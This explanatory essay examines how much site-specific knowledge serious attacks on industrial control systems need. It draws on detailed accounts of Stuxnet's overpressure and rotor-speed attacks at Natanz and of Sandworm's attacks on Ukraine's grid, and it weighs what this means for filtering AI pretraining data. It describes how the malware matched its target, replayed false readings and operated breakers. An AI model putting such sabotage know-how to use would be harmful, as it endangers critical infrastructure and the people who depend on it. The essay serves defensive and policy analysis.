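# Knowledge of particular targets in serious cyberattacks, and what it means for filtering AI training data

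## What an attacker can work out and what must be found out

A cyberattack is an attempt to use computers and networks to spy on, disrupt or damage someone else's systems. Most attackers want money or secrets, but a few have stopped machinery, cut off electricity or wrecked equipment. Researchers have studied these attacks closely since 2010, when security firms discovered Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant.

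Anyone who plans a serious cyberattack has to know how to break into computers and misuse them, and also has to know a good deal about the victim. A long-standing claim, in its strongest form, is that technique is general but the facts that decide whether a serious attack succeeds are specific to one target. On this view, skilled people publish and teach technique, and a clever newcomer could rediscover much of it from an understanding of how computers work. The facts about the target include which controller runs which pump, where the engineers set the alarm limit, and which administrator's password opens the next machine. Nobody can work these out from intelligence or general learning, so somebody has to observe, read or steal them.

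### Four kinds of knowledge

A division of an attacker's knowledge into technique and facts about the victim is too coarse to test the claim. It leaves out knowledge about products and doesn't separate what a victim has published from what it keeps private.

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | In a burglary | In an attack on a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| General technique | Methods that work on many targets | How to pick an ordinary lock | How a deceptive email gets someone to open a file |
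| Product knowledge | How one make of device, protocol or software behaves | How long one model of alarm waits before it sounds | How one manufacturer's controllers format their messages |
| Published target particulars | Openly available facts about one site | The floor plan in an estate agent's listing | A press release that names the equipment a supplier installed |
| Private target particulars | Facts about one site that its owner has not released | The alarm code, and the week the family is away | The network layout, the control settings, the passwords |

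Some of this knowledge is non-derivable, meaning that an attacker can't work it out from general knowledge because the facts could have been different. For example, the engineer who numbered a plant's pumps could have numbered them in another order, and even a perfect reasoner with every textbook would not know which order the engineer chose. All facts about particular targets are partly arbitrary in this way.

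Product knowledge also has to be found out. A manufacturer picks a message format more or less arbitrarily, so nobody can deduce it from physics or logic. Unlike knowledge of a single site, what someone learns by reading the manual or taking a unit apart applies at every site that uses the product. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) reports that ten companies held 67 percent of the world market for factory automation in 2019, and that a safety device attackers targeted in 2017 was in use at 18,000 other locations. Even so, the attackers would have had to modify their malware for each new target.

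An attacker can also guess some particulars that can't be derived, because people leave factory passwords unchanged and engineers follow conventions when they name things. Where the possibilities are few and a wrong guess does no harm, the attacker can try them all. Cary and Cebul describe malware that worked in a similar way. Its makers built in the intelligence they had and left the program to search and guess for the rest. The strongest form of the claim therefore needs a small amendment: an attacker must find out the particulars that have too many possible values to guess, or that are too dangerous to get wrong.

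These distinctions matter for a proposed AI safeguard called pretraining data filtering. A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Developers commonly deal with dangerous knowledge afterwards by training the model to decline certain requests, but this can leave the knowledge available to anyone who finds a way round the refusal. With filtering, developers remove chosen material from the collection before pretraining starts, so that the model never learns it. The model could still acquire the knowledge in two obvious ways. A capable model may work out the missing material from what remains, which is a real prospect for general technique. Or the model may receive the material later as in-context information, such as a manual that a user supplies,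 a web page or the results of a network scan, which filtering the training text does not prevent. A model cannot work out non-derivable facts, so for those the main concern is in-context information.

### The parts of an industrial control system

Much of the argument about target particulars concerns industrial control systems, which are the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process such as a pipeline or a water works. In Cary and Cebul's account, sensors measure some aspect of the process, such as gas pressure in a pipe, and actuators, such as pump motors, change it. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the sensors and sends commands to the actuators according to a program written for the purpose. If pressure falls, for example, the controller increases the pumps' output. Operators monitor the process and change settings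 on screens called human-machine interfaces. A database called the data historian stores readings and commands. Some plants also have a networked safety system that steps in when conditions become dangerous, and purely mechanical protections, such as pressure relief valves, that hackers cannot reach.

This hardware and software is called operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from the information technology (IT) used in offices. Engineers look after OT and computer technicians look after IT, and the two groups worry about different things. Assante and Lee (2015) observe in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* that a loss of service may be very serious for a business that depends on its IT, but that in a plant it is more worrying if someone manipulates the sensors or the process, because that can defeat the systems that protect human life.

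Plants also vary an unusual amount. Cary and Cebul explain that a company that makes the same product in two factories may run two very different control systems, because the floor plans, local regulations and makes of machinery differ. They regard this variation as a natural barrier to repeating an attack at a second site.

To get past the barrier, an attacker needs process comprehension, which means understanding the plant and its controls well enough to predict what a manipulation will do. Their example is an attacker who wants to burst a pipeline by raising the pressure. The attacker has to know how much pressure that takes, where the pipeline's controls sit on the network, which pumps serve the section, which protocol those pumps use, and which safety features could prevent the burst. Of these, only the protocol counts as product knowledge in the table above. The rest is specific to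 the site, although an engineer who knew the grade and thickness of the pipe could estimate the pressure.

### Entering and learning, then building and testing

Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee gave the best-known account of how attackers gain such an understanding. Assante had been chief security officer of the corporation that oversees reliability standards for the North American grid, and Lee had been a cyber operations officer in the US Air Force. Writing for defenders, they started from the "kill chain", a step-by-step description of intrusions that analysts at the arms company Lockheed Martin had published in 2011 with office networks in mind. They argued that an attack on an industrial process requires two such chains, one after the other.

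Stage 1 is espionage, in which the attacker studies the target, largely from open sources such as search engines, company announcements and the social media profiles of staff, then chooses a way in, enters, sets up a reliable means of control and begins to explore and copy. Much of what the attacker wants may be outside the plant. Assante and Lee stress that corporate networks hold a significant amount of information about the process and its engineering, and that an attacker may break into a supplier or partner to get project files. The attacker can skip the whole stage if the owner has connected control equipment directly to the internet or entrusted its documents to a third party that has already been breached.

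In Stage 2 the attacker uses the stolen data to build a capability that will affect this one installation in the intended way. This work normally happens out of the defenders' sight, and it can take long enough to leave a considerable gap between the stages. The attacker then tests the capability on similar or identically configured systems, which may mean buying the same industrial equipment. The attacker delivers and triggers it only after testing, perhaps while feeding the operators false readings so that everything looks normal.

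Ignorance can hurt the attacker even before Stage 2. An attempt to list the devices on an industrial network may interrupt communications that the process depends on, or disable a communication card. Cary and Cebul cite a report that one copy of Havex, a spying program, was exposed in 2014 when it accidentally set off an emergency shutdown at a plant. Assante and Lee also tested their model on two cases, one of which was Havex. Havex's operators gathered data from thousands of sites over at least three years, and by late 2015 nobody had documented any attempt to use the data for a physical attack.

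The other case is Stuxnet, the only one of the two to go through both stages. This is thin evidence for a general model, and the two authors concede that forensic evidence from industrial intrusions is sparse. They rely more on engineering sense than on a count of attacks. They also argue for less than the strong form of the claim. They rank attacks by difficulty, and rate a simple denial of service, which stops a control system from working, as far easier than manipulating the process in a designed way or keeping the option to strike again. An attacker therefore needs more knowledge to achieve a more precise effect.

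### The claim in strategic studies

A few years earlier, scholars of war had come to a similar view while asking whether cyberattack was about to upset the balance between strong and weak states. In *Cyber-Weapons*, Rid and McBurney (2012) placed the instruments of attack on a spectrum from generic tools with low destructive potential to specific weapons with high destructive potential. They compared the generic tools to paintball guns, which anyone can buy, and the specific weapons to modern anti-radiation missiles, because the builder has to program intelligence about the target into the weapon. They hypothesized that greater destructive potential requires more money, intelligence and time, and shrinks the set of targets on which the weapon will work.

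They concluded that criminals might well trade modules of malware on the black market, but that the target information a potent weapon needs is unlikely to be on general sale. Schneier on Security's *On Cyberwar Hype* reprinted part of this conclusion. The text that AI developers gather in bulk from public sources resembles such a market in one respect. It contains plenty of material that many people have had reason to write down and share, but few details as specific as the settings of a particular pumping station.

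*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) disputes what it calls the Cyber Revolution thesis, which holds that the internet favours weaker powers, makes offence easier than defence, and undermines deterrence because attackers can stay anonymous. Citing the complexity of Stuxnet's weaponization, Lindsay argues that cyber offence is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally suppose. He also argues that the capability adds at most a little to the power that strong states already have over weak ones. His argument sometimes only loosely supports the claim about target particulars, because the obstacles he describes are social and technical uncertainties in general, and missing facts about the victim are only part of these.

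Joyce (2016) was head of Tailored Access Operations, the unit of the US National Security Agency that breaks into foreign networks, when he gave the security conference talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*. He said his staff take the time to know a network better than the people who designed it and the people who defend it. The Register (2016) reported a slightly more careful version, in which this is true "in many cases". According to Wired's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System*, he said this was because owners know which technologies they meant to use, whereas "we know the technologies that are actually in use in that network".

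If that is right, even a full set of the owner's plans would mislead an attacker in places, because the network no longer matches them and keeps changing. The *Conclusions* (2017) to a volume edited by George Perkovich and Ariel Levite note that routine maintenance can disrupt a cyber capability, so the attacker must watch the targeted network constantly. Joyce also played down secret software flaws, saying that persistence and focus will get an attacker into a large network without them. He was describing espionage against computer networks in general, so his remarks extend the claim well beyond factories but offer little evidence about sabotage.

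Dale Peterson, a specialist in control system security, argued in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that weapons against industrial systems are easier to build than strategists suppose, as Chemical Facility Security News (2013) reported with approval. He calls the equipment "insecure by design". Many controllers carry out commands without checking who sent them, and an attacker may then need only product knowledge and a connection to do harm.

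### What "serious" can mean

Peterson and his opponents may mean different things by a "serious" attack, and whether the claim holds depends heavily on the definition. One possible definition is an attack that damages a particular machine in a particular way without the operators noticing. Under that definition the claim is nearly true by definition, because an attacker must understand a process to produce a designed effect in it. The only open questions are how much the attacker must know and how the attacker learns it. A defender who falls back on this definition whenever a counterexample appears protects the claim from refutation but makes it uninteresting.

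Strategic value is another candidate, meaning whether the attackers gain enough to justify the cost. Knowledge of a particular target makes a potent weapon possible, but a weapon built around one plant is hard to use again, and Rid and McBurney doubted for this reason that anyone could coerce an enemy with it. According to a summary of later research from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and was relatively ineffective.

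"Serious" can also mean total damage, counted in money lost and people harmed across all the victims. The claim is weakest on this reading. Cary and Cebul point out that attackers who want to lock files for ransom or wipe them may need only access to the network. Acton (2017), in *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions*, accepts that cyber weapons can be highly discriminating but notes that many of the publicly known attacks had distinctly imprecise effects on their targets. Imprecise attacks can still do harm on a large scale, and code that doesn't depend on a particular site can run at thousands of sites.

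## Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, according to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, the main analysis of the code by the security company Symantec. It was designed to damage industrial machinery only if it found one particular arrangement of equipment, which analysts later matched to the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. An attack this selective is the kind most likely to require detailed knowledge of a single target.

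The known versions of Stuxnet contain two different attacks, both meant to break centrifuges. One raises the pressure of the gas inside them, and the other changes the speed at which they spin. Most public knowledge of the code comes from separate work by Symantec's researchers and by Ralph Langner, a specialist in control system security. Langner (2011) complained that Symantec had confirmed many of his findings about the overpressure attack without crediting him, which at least suggests that the findings are sound.

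### A plant that expected its machines to break

To make fuel for most reactors, or a bomb, engineers must raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in natural uranium. At Natanz they spin the uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, in centrifuges with tall rotors, so that the slightly heavier molecules collect towards the wall. One centrifuge separates the isotopes only a little, so engineers pipe groups of centrifuges together in a series of stages, called a cascade, and pass the gas from stage to stage.

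Iran's standard centrifuge was the IR-1. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) traces it to a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. Iran never got it to run reliably. Langner estimates that the machines did at best half the work they could do in theory, probably because Iran had lowered the gas pressure to reduce stress on the rotors. But Iran could build IR-1s faster than they broke, so it ran thousands of them and accepted that some would keep failing.

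During the years of the attack, each cascade held 164 IR-1 centrifuges in 15 stages. Gas entered at stage 10, the largest, which had 24. Enriched gas left at one end and depleted gas at the other. The stages at the two ends had only two and four centrifuges.

An ordinary cascade can't keep running when it loses machines at this rate, so Iran built an unusual protection system. Each centrifuge had three valves that closed when it began to vibrate, cutting it off from the cascade so that engineers could replace it while its neighbours kept running. But once the valves had shut off several centrifuges in the same stage, the pressure in the remaining ones rose. Gas centrifuges work in a near vacuum, so a slight rise in pressure makes them less efficient and a larger one strains the rotor. At about 100 millibars the gas turns solid at room temperature.

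Iran dealt with this by fitting every stage with an exhaust valve. When the pressure in a stage went over a set limit, a small controller opened the valve and released gas into a dump system, which other plants keep for emergencies.

Langner calls this a workaround on top of a workaround. The original European cascade had no such valves, and he thinks Pakistan probably never needed them. So someone who understood centrifuges perfectly and had the plans of the older plants might have predicted that Iran needed some way to relieve the pressure at Natanz, but could not have known which method its engineers chose.

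### The overpressure attack

The earlier of the two attacks used this protection system against the centrifuges. Someone submitted a copy of its code to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was until years later. *Stuxnet 0.5*, Symantec's 2013 analysis of this version by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, traces the project to November 2005, when somebody registered the servers that the program would contact.

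The code went onto the large Siemens controllers that ran the protection system, each of which could serve six cascades. It sat between the controller's normal program and the plant's valves and sensors, and most of the time it passed signals through unchanged. When the attack started, it recorded 21 seconds of ordinary readings and replayed them in a loop to both the operators' screens and the normal program. It then closed all the centrifuge valves in the two stages at each end of the cascade, which stopped gas from leaving, and at least half of the valves in the stages between. It left the feed stage open, so gas kept flowing in and the pressure rose.

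The exhaust valves should have prevented this. Langner thinks, though he isn't certain, that the code upset the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the small controllers registered any pressure as normal. The code also had to falsify the readings of the sensors at the feed and both outlets, which would otherwise have shut off the feed and raised an alarm. In Langner's view, such fine adjustments required extremely detailed intelligence about the plant.

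Analysts disagree about how much harm the attackers wanted to do. McDonald and colleagues think the code was meant to raise the pressure to five times its normal level, which would cause serious damage and might solidify the gas. Langner thinks the attackers took care to avoid a catastrophe, because Iranian engineers could fairly easily have found the cause if hundreds of centrifuges had failed at once. In his view, the aim was to strain the rotors so that they wore out early.

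The attackers could not count on controlling the code once it was inside, because the computers that mattered were unlikely to have an internet connection. The code therefore had to recognise the right plant by itself. Engineers give each valve and sensor a label, and the code read these labels from the engineers' project files. Each label had to name one of eight modules, A21 to A28, and one of 18 cascades. The module names fit public descriptions of modules A24, A26 and A28 at Natanz. The device numbers had to fit 15 stages and the right maximum number of centrifuges in each. A cascade also needed 163 or 164 centrifuge valves. The code picked the six candidates that matched best, and it repeated the whole inspection whenever an engineer loaded a new program onto the controller.

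The code accepted labels in several formats. It could handle centrifuges numbered by stage, by a running count, or by position in a grid of 43 columns and four rows, and the parts of a label could be separated by spaces, hyphens, underscores or nothing. Presumably the developers did not know which convention the plant used, or knew that it used several. They also did not need to know in advance the address through which the controller reached each valve, because the code looked it up from the labels. Stuxnet thus did some of its own searching, like the malware that Cary and Cebul describe, but it could do so only because its developers already knew roughly what the labels would look like.

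Even at the right plant, the code waited, in some cases for about 30 days, until enrichment was running steadily. At least one cascade had to have been operating for more than 35 days, or all of them combined for more than 297. Most pressure readings had to be in an expected range. Between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves, which control flow into and out of stages and whole cascades, had to have opened in the previous two days. The attackers evidently knew roughly how often those valves opened in an ordinary week.

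This precision also made the attack fragile. Langner judges that the slightest oversight, or any change to the plant's configuration, would have left the attack with no effect or crashed the controller's program, which Iranian engineers would soon have noticed. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and the number of stages in its cascades, and he says either change would have made the attack useless. "Any change" is probably too strong, since the code tolerated anything from three to 30 pressure sensors on the stages of a cascade. But it had no such tolerance for the basic shape of the cascade, so the attackers' knowledge of Natanz was useful only until Iran changed that shape.

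### The rotor-speed attack

In June 2009 the attackers finished a version with a much simpler attack, which targeted the drive system that sets the speed of the rotors instead of the protection system. At Natanz a smaller Siemens controller ran the motors of each cascade through frequency converters, power supplies that set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its current. The world learned of Stuxnet after VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, found a version with this attack in June 2010.

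According to Symantec, the code looked for a particular model of controller with a particular communications module attached. It went ahead only if it found at least 33 frequency converters made by Vacon in Finland, Fararo Paya in Tehran, or both. It then monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. If they were, it raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz and let normal operation resume after 15 minutes. About 27 days later it lowered the frequency towards 2 hertz and raised it again to 1,064, which took 50 minutes, and it continued to alternate between the two sequences.

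The numbers fit the IR-1. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) is a report from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group that follows nuclear programmes. It gives the IR-1's nominal frequency as 1,064 hertz, a figure the institute got in 2008 from an official of a government that tracked Iran's centrifuges. At 1,410 hertz, the rotor wall would move at 443 metres per second, which is within the range at which its aluminium tube breaks, about 440 to 450. Slowing the machine down is also dangerous. Langner explains that an IR-1 normally spins faster than certain critical speeds at which it vibrates, and it can break each time it passes through one.

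An engineer could calculate a rotor's breaking speed from its alloy and dimensions, but would have to learn some other way which company's converters Iran had bought. Iran had used suppliers in several countries and had changed them several times. It had not declared the makes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant regularly, and officials close to the agency told Albright and colleagues that the IAEA did not know them. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either of the makes Stuxnet targeted. They concluded that if Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's developers had information that the inspectors lacked.

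Still, the rotor-speed attack required much less knowledge than the overpressure attack, which Langner rates as about ten times more complex. The attackers did not have to know how the 164 centrifuges were divided into stages, how engineers labelled the valves, or how the exhaust valves worked. They also did not need the exact speed at which Iran ran its centrifuges, because the code accepted a range of speeds. That range included both the nominal speed and 1,007 hertz, the lower speed that an official told the institute Iran often used.

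The attackers also took less trouble to hide the rotor-speed attack. Langner found that only the overpressure code played recorded readings to the operators, although many accounts of Stuxnet say this happened while the rotors changed speed. The rotor-speed code suspended the normal program, and any screen that took its data from the controller would have kept showing the last values it had received. Rotor speed is constant in normal running, so a frozen number would not have looked odd. Langner suggests that someone in the hall who took off his ear protection might have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down and speeding up again. The attackers needed less knowledge of the plant partly because they had become less worried about discovery.

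### How the attackers learned about the plant

The United States and Israel, which most researchers hold responsible, have never published an account of the operation. Researchers have to use the code and what officials have told journalists to work out how the attackers learned about Natanz.

Symantec assumed that Stuxnet's creators began with the schematics of the control system, because engineers configure every controller differently. An insider might have stolen these documents, or an early version of Stuxnet or another spying program might have collected them. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012, from interviews with officials, that the operation began with a program that mapped the plant's computers. *W32.Duqu*, by Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, describes malware discovered later, in 2011, that was nearly identical to Stuxnet but designed for espionage. They concluded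 that it came from Stuxnet's creators or from someone with access to Stuxnet's source code. Duqu was discovered too late to show how anyone learned about Natanz, but it suggests that people with Stuxnet's code went looking for more information.

Langner doubts that a spying program could have provided enough information. He argues that both attacks required an understanding of the plant's design and operation that nobody could have got by analysing the network traffic and computer configurations at Natanz. He expects that the attackers drew on people who had already sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme by supplying it with doctored equipment.

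Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, gives a general reason for thinking so. Engineers pass on much of the knowledge needed to run an industrial plant by word of mouth and never write it down, so an attacker needs human spies to get it. Her example is the methods and settings that Iran used to control the pressure in its centrifuges, which she says computers generally don't hold. This goes a little too far, because the overpressure code found the valves and pressure sensors by reading files on the engineers' computers. But a saboteur who wants to stay hidden also has to know how the staff react to a failed centrifuge and how much disturbance they regard as normal, and a list of labels doesn't include that. Langner's argument is also weak, because he infers from the finished code what the attackers must have learned from people, and he can't exclude the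 possibility that stolen documents contained more of it than he supposes.

Langner's argument about testing is stronger. The program was too complicated for anyone to expect it to work untested, and a centrifuge responds to changes in pressure or speed quite differently when it has gas in it. He concludes that the attackers must have built a fully working cascade of IR-1s and run it with real uranium hexafluoride. News reports support part of this. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the program on centrifuges like Iran's at its Dimona nuclear complex, and Sanger wrote that the United States had used machines surrendered by Libya, another of Khan's customers. These reports rely largely on unnamed sources and don't establish that the testers had a whole cascade with gas in it.

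The attackers could draw on physics and engineering but evidently did not rely on either to predict how an IR-1 would behave. The test machines would have given them product knowledge, since IR-1s ought to behave much the same wherever they are installed. However, very few people could buy an IR-1 or obtain the gas.

The attackers also had to know who went in and out of the plant. The overpressure version could spread only inside the project files of Siemens's engineering software, so somebody had to bring it to the right computer on a laptop or a USB stick. The 2009 version did not need those files, because it could copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. Langner takes this as a sign that the attackers had lost their direct route into Natanz. Symantec traced 12,000 infections by the later versions back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran.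 In Langner's account, the carriers were contractors, who had weaker security than the plant and good reasons to connect their laptops to its most critical equipment. Infected computers also reported basic details to the attackers' servers, which could have shown them who else the contractors worked for.

Journalists later reported that the attackers had help from someone with access to Natanz. In 2019 Yahoo News said that the Dutch intelligence service had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the American and Israeli services. The engineer reportedly visited Natanz several times, supplied information about its configuration and helped to get the malware in. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant named the recruit as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer rather than an Iranian one, and reported that the malware had cost a billion dollars to develop. The security writer Cluley relayed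 the story in English in *Stuxnet*.

The two accounts differ on the man's nationality, and both depend on intelligence sources that outsiders cannot check, so it is hard to know how much to believe. The 2024 report also linked the delivery to water pumps that van Sabben installed, but Langner objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet. An insider would fit Langner's view that somebody carried the first version in by hand. But a courier would not need to know anything about the pressure controllers, and only the 2019 account describes the recruit as an important source of information about the plant.

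### Damage and cost

The usual figure for the damage, 1,000 centrifuges, comes from Albright and colleagues, who noticed in the IAEA's quarterly reports that Iran had removed and replaced about that many IR-1s in late 2009 or early 2010. That is six cascades, or more than a tenth of the 8,692 centrifuges Iran had installed by November 2009. The trouble was concentrated in module A26. Inspectors reported in February 2010 that Iran had disconnected the centrifuges in 11 of the module's 18 cascades.

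They called their assessment preliminary, and there are good reasons to be careful with it. IR-1s often broke, and officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to ten percent a year, or about 870 machines at a plant of that size. Losing 1,000 within a few months is well above this rate. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also explain the losses, although Albright and colleagues wondered why a bad batch would have taken so long to fail. They found no sign of similar damage in module A24, perhaps because it used other makes of converter. The rotor-speed code did not interfere with the plant's safety systems, which may have emptied some centrifuges of gas before they could crash. Iran's output of enriched uranium also rose during the months when the centrifuges were supposedly breaking.

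Iranian officials have admitted that a cyberattack took place but played down its effects. President Ahmadinejad spoke of problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". Langner notes that nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so in theory it may have had nothing to do with the failures. Even less is known about the overpressure attack. McDonald and colleagues suspect that it did not fully achieve its aims, because the attackers later switched to a different method.

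Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme are even further apart. Langner puts it at two years and Slayton at less than three months. Langner argues that the attackers never wanted to destroy the centrifuges en masse. In the summer of 2010 Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so in his view wrecking every working machine at once would have delayed the programme no longer than a series of mysterious breakdowns that made its engineers doubt their own competence. He may be right, but his theory is hard to disprove because almost any amount of damage short of a disaster would be consistent with it.

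Symantec guessed that five to ten core developers could have written the 2009 version in about six months, not counting testers and managers. The Dutch figure of a billion dollars is far more than that work would cost. A commenter on Cluley's article says that two security researchers, Mikko Hypponen and Costin Raiu, doubted this figure, and that Raiu put the cost at $20 million. Part of the gap may come from what each estimate includes, since a few programmers cost very little compared with years of espionage and a secret set of uranium centrifuges.

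The Belfer Center's conclusion that the attackers probably spent more than the defenders rests on Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2017), the most careful comparison of the two sides. In her analysis, intelligence was the largest expense, and both sides spent mostly on skilled people, such as hackers, system administrators and nuclear engineers, and less on technology. She adds that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at far more than they spent, so the expense did not deter the attackers and might not deter others.

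Langner breaks down the development cost differently. He estimates that well over half went into hiding the attack. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) reprints a fuller version of the passage, in which Langner attributes most of that share to the overpressure attack and its working test cascade. The two views are compatible, because the attackers needed much of their intelligence to stay hidden. But if Langner is right, the cost of Stuxnet is a poor guide to what sabotage costs in general. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery could do without much of the knowledge, and Langner thinks that much of the method would carry over to plants with standard equipment.

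In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, a review of Slayton's article, Valeriano (2017) objects that Slayton relied on a single case that is "likely an outlier". Natanz was isolated from outside networks, and its defences cost little compared with the enormous operation against it. The objection also applies to anyone who cites Stuxnet as proof that serious attacks need deep knowledge of their targets. Stuxnet shows that a covert attack on a secret and unusual plant needed such knowledge, but most plants are neither secret nor so unusual.

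### Sorting what the authors knew

The table below sorts ten things that Stuxnet's developers knew or probably knew by their status when the code was being written. Some private facts have since become public, because Iranian television showed the plant's control screens and analysts such as Langner published their findings. Anyone can now read how the cascades were divided into stages in 2009, though this would be little use against the plant as Iran later rebuilt it.

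| What the authors knew | Attack | Kind of knowledge | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to intercept signals and replay old readings | Overpressure | General technique | The idea works against many control systems |
| How Siemens controllers load and run their programs | Both | Product knowledge | It is the same wherever these models are in use |
| What pressure and speed an IR-1 can stand | Both | Product knowledge | It applies to every IR-1, though few people had one to test |
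| That a cascade had 164 centrifuges, and what the modules were called | Overpressure | Published target particulars | IAEA reports and other public descriptions gave these facts |
| How the 164 centrifuges were divided among 15 stages | Overpressure | Private target particulars | Iran chose this layout, which resembled Pakistan's, and showed it on television only later |
| That each stage had an exhaust valve with its own pressure controller | Overpressure | Private target particulars | This was Iran's own answer to its unreliable machines |
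| How the plant's engineers labelled valves and sensors | Overpressure | Private target particulars | The labels loosely followed an industry standard, but the numbering was local |
| How often the auxiliary valves opened in normal running | Overpressure | Private target particulars | Someone had to observe the plant or see its records |
| Which controllers and frequency converters Iran had installed | Both (converters: rotor speed only) | Private target particulars | Iran kept these details even from the IAEA's inspectors |
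| Which outside firms' staff connected laptops to the plant's equipment | Rotor speed | Private target particulars | A contract might be public, but what its engineers did on site was not |

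## Three attacks on Ukraine's power grid, 2015 to 2022

A Russian group known as Sandworm cut off electricity in Ukraine in December 2015, December 2016 and October 2022. MITRE ATT&CK's *Sandworm Team*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers and their methods, attributes all three attacks to the group. Analysts suspect that Russian military intelligence was also behind another attack, which defenders stopped in April 2022. Valeriano's objection to Stuxnet, that one unusual case proves little, applies less to these repeated attacks.

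A blackout is easier to cause than hidden damage to a centrifuge. Electricity reaches homes through substations, where large switches called circuit breakers can interrupt the current. Operators open and close many of these breakers from a distant control room, so anyone who can send the same commands can cut off customers' power. The attacker still has to gain access to the control equipment, find out which breakers it operates, and stop the staff from closing them again.

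### 2015: attackers at the operators' screens

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers opened breakers at three regional distribution companies within half an hour of one another, and about 225,000 customers lost power. The United States sent investigators, whose findings appear in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, published by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. The investigators relied on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations because they could not examine the technical evidence. According to the staff, several people had operated the breakers from outside, using either remote administration tools already on the companies' computers or industrial control software run over the companies' remote-access connections. The companies believed the attackers had stolen valid passwords beforehand.

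The passwords probably came from the office networks. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by a security training institute and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, traces the intrusion to emails with Microsoft Office documents attached. Staff who opened a document and agreed to run its built-in scripts installed a spying program called BlackEnergy, so the attackers did not need a software flaw. The attackers caused the blackout by hand, using the control systems much as an operator would. Neither BlackEnergy nor the program they used at the end to wipe computers could cause a blackout.

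The attackers needed less knowledge because they worked by hand. A program that opens a breaker has to contain, or find, the address of the right device and the correct form of the command, but the company's own software supplies both for a person at an operator's screen. The method also suited the three companies because, as SANS and E-ISAC point out, they had automated their networks enough for someone to open breakers remotely at many substations.

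To slow the recovery, the attackers had to know more. They wrote malicious firmware that permanently disabled the converters linking substation equipment to the network, which mostly required knowledge of the product. They also set the backup power supplies of some servers to switch off, so they had to find out what supplies the companies had and how staff managed them. In one case they flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report the outage. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours, but they were still running their networks under constraints two months later.

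SANS and E-ISAC concluded that the attackers' strongest capability was long-term reconnaissance, rather than their tools or expertise. Weaknesses in the companies' defences would have let them stay inside for six months or more while they learned the three networks. This is indirect evidence for the claim about knowledge of particular targets. Nobody reported seeing reconnaissance before the intrusions, and the analysts inferred it largely from how well the attackers coordinated the strikes. CISA says only that extensive reconnaissance "probably" came first. Two of the study's three authors, Assante and Lee, had created the two-stage model that the study found the attack had followed from start to finish. Equipment suppliers had also posted details online of the makes and versions of the devices that control substations, so some of what the attackers needed was public.

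### 2016: standard protocols and automated searching

A year later the attackers used a program to operate the breakers. ESET, a Slovak security company, named the program Industroyer, and Dragos, an American industrial security company, named it CRASHOVERRIDE. *Detection Engineering in Industrial Control Systems* (McFail, Hanna and Rebori-Carretero, 2021) places the attack at the Pivnichna substation on the night of 17 December 2016, when parts of Kyiv and the surrounding region lost power.

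The first analysts had little more than the program to work from. Joe Slowik of Dragos later obtained logs and other evidence from the victim's network, and he used them in *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) to reconstruct the weeks before the blackout. He calls the attackers Electrum and thinks they may earlier have been the team that developed Sandworm's industrial tools. They may have started sending deceptive emails in January 2016, and they were inside the office network by October at the latest. On 1 December they reached a computer connected to the control network.

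On 12 December they began working from a database server there, which probably held process data and had connections to many other machines. They then tried one administrator's password on more than 100 computers, addressing each by name. Slowik takes this as a strong sign that they had already surveyed the network during the previous 11 days. They continued surveying and running checks until about 15 December, then started copying the malware to the computers they had chosen.

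Most of this required only general technique. The attackers used stolen passwords and tools that were already on the computers or freely available, and Slowik says even a junior security tester would recognise their methods. The final program required specialised knowledge. It had a shared launcher and separate modules for four communication standards that grid equipment uses. Knowledge of these standards is product knowledge, but the modules differed in how many particulars of the target the attackers had to supply.

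Two of the modules used closely related protocols that are common in Europe. Each needed a settings file listing the numbers of individual control points, such as breakers, and one also needed the network address of the equipment. The third could take a list of addresses, but it could also search the local network for devices and then collect the control points of their switches and breakers. The fourth needed no settings. It ran on a computer that already controlled equipment, where it looked for switching commands under standard names.

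Cary and Cebul contrast Industroyer with Stuxnet to distinguish two ways of attacking an industrial process. With full process comprehension, which they illustrate with Stuxnet, the attackers know each piece of equipment they will affect and program every step in advance. In the other approach, the attackers build in whatever information they have about the target, and the malware guesses and searches for the rest. The difference is one of degree, since Stuxnet also did some searching, but Industroyer's searching modules could run without any description of the substation.

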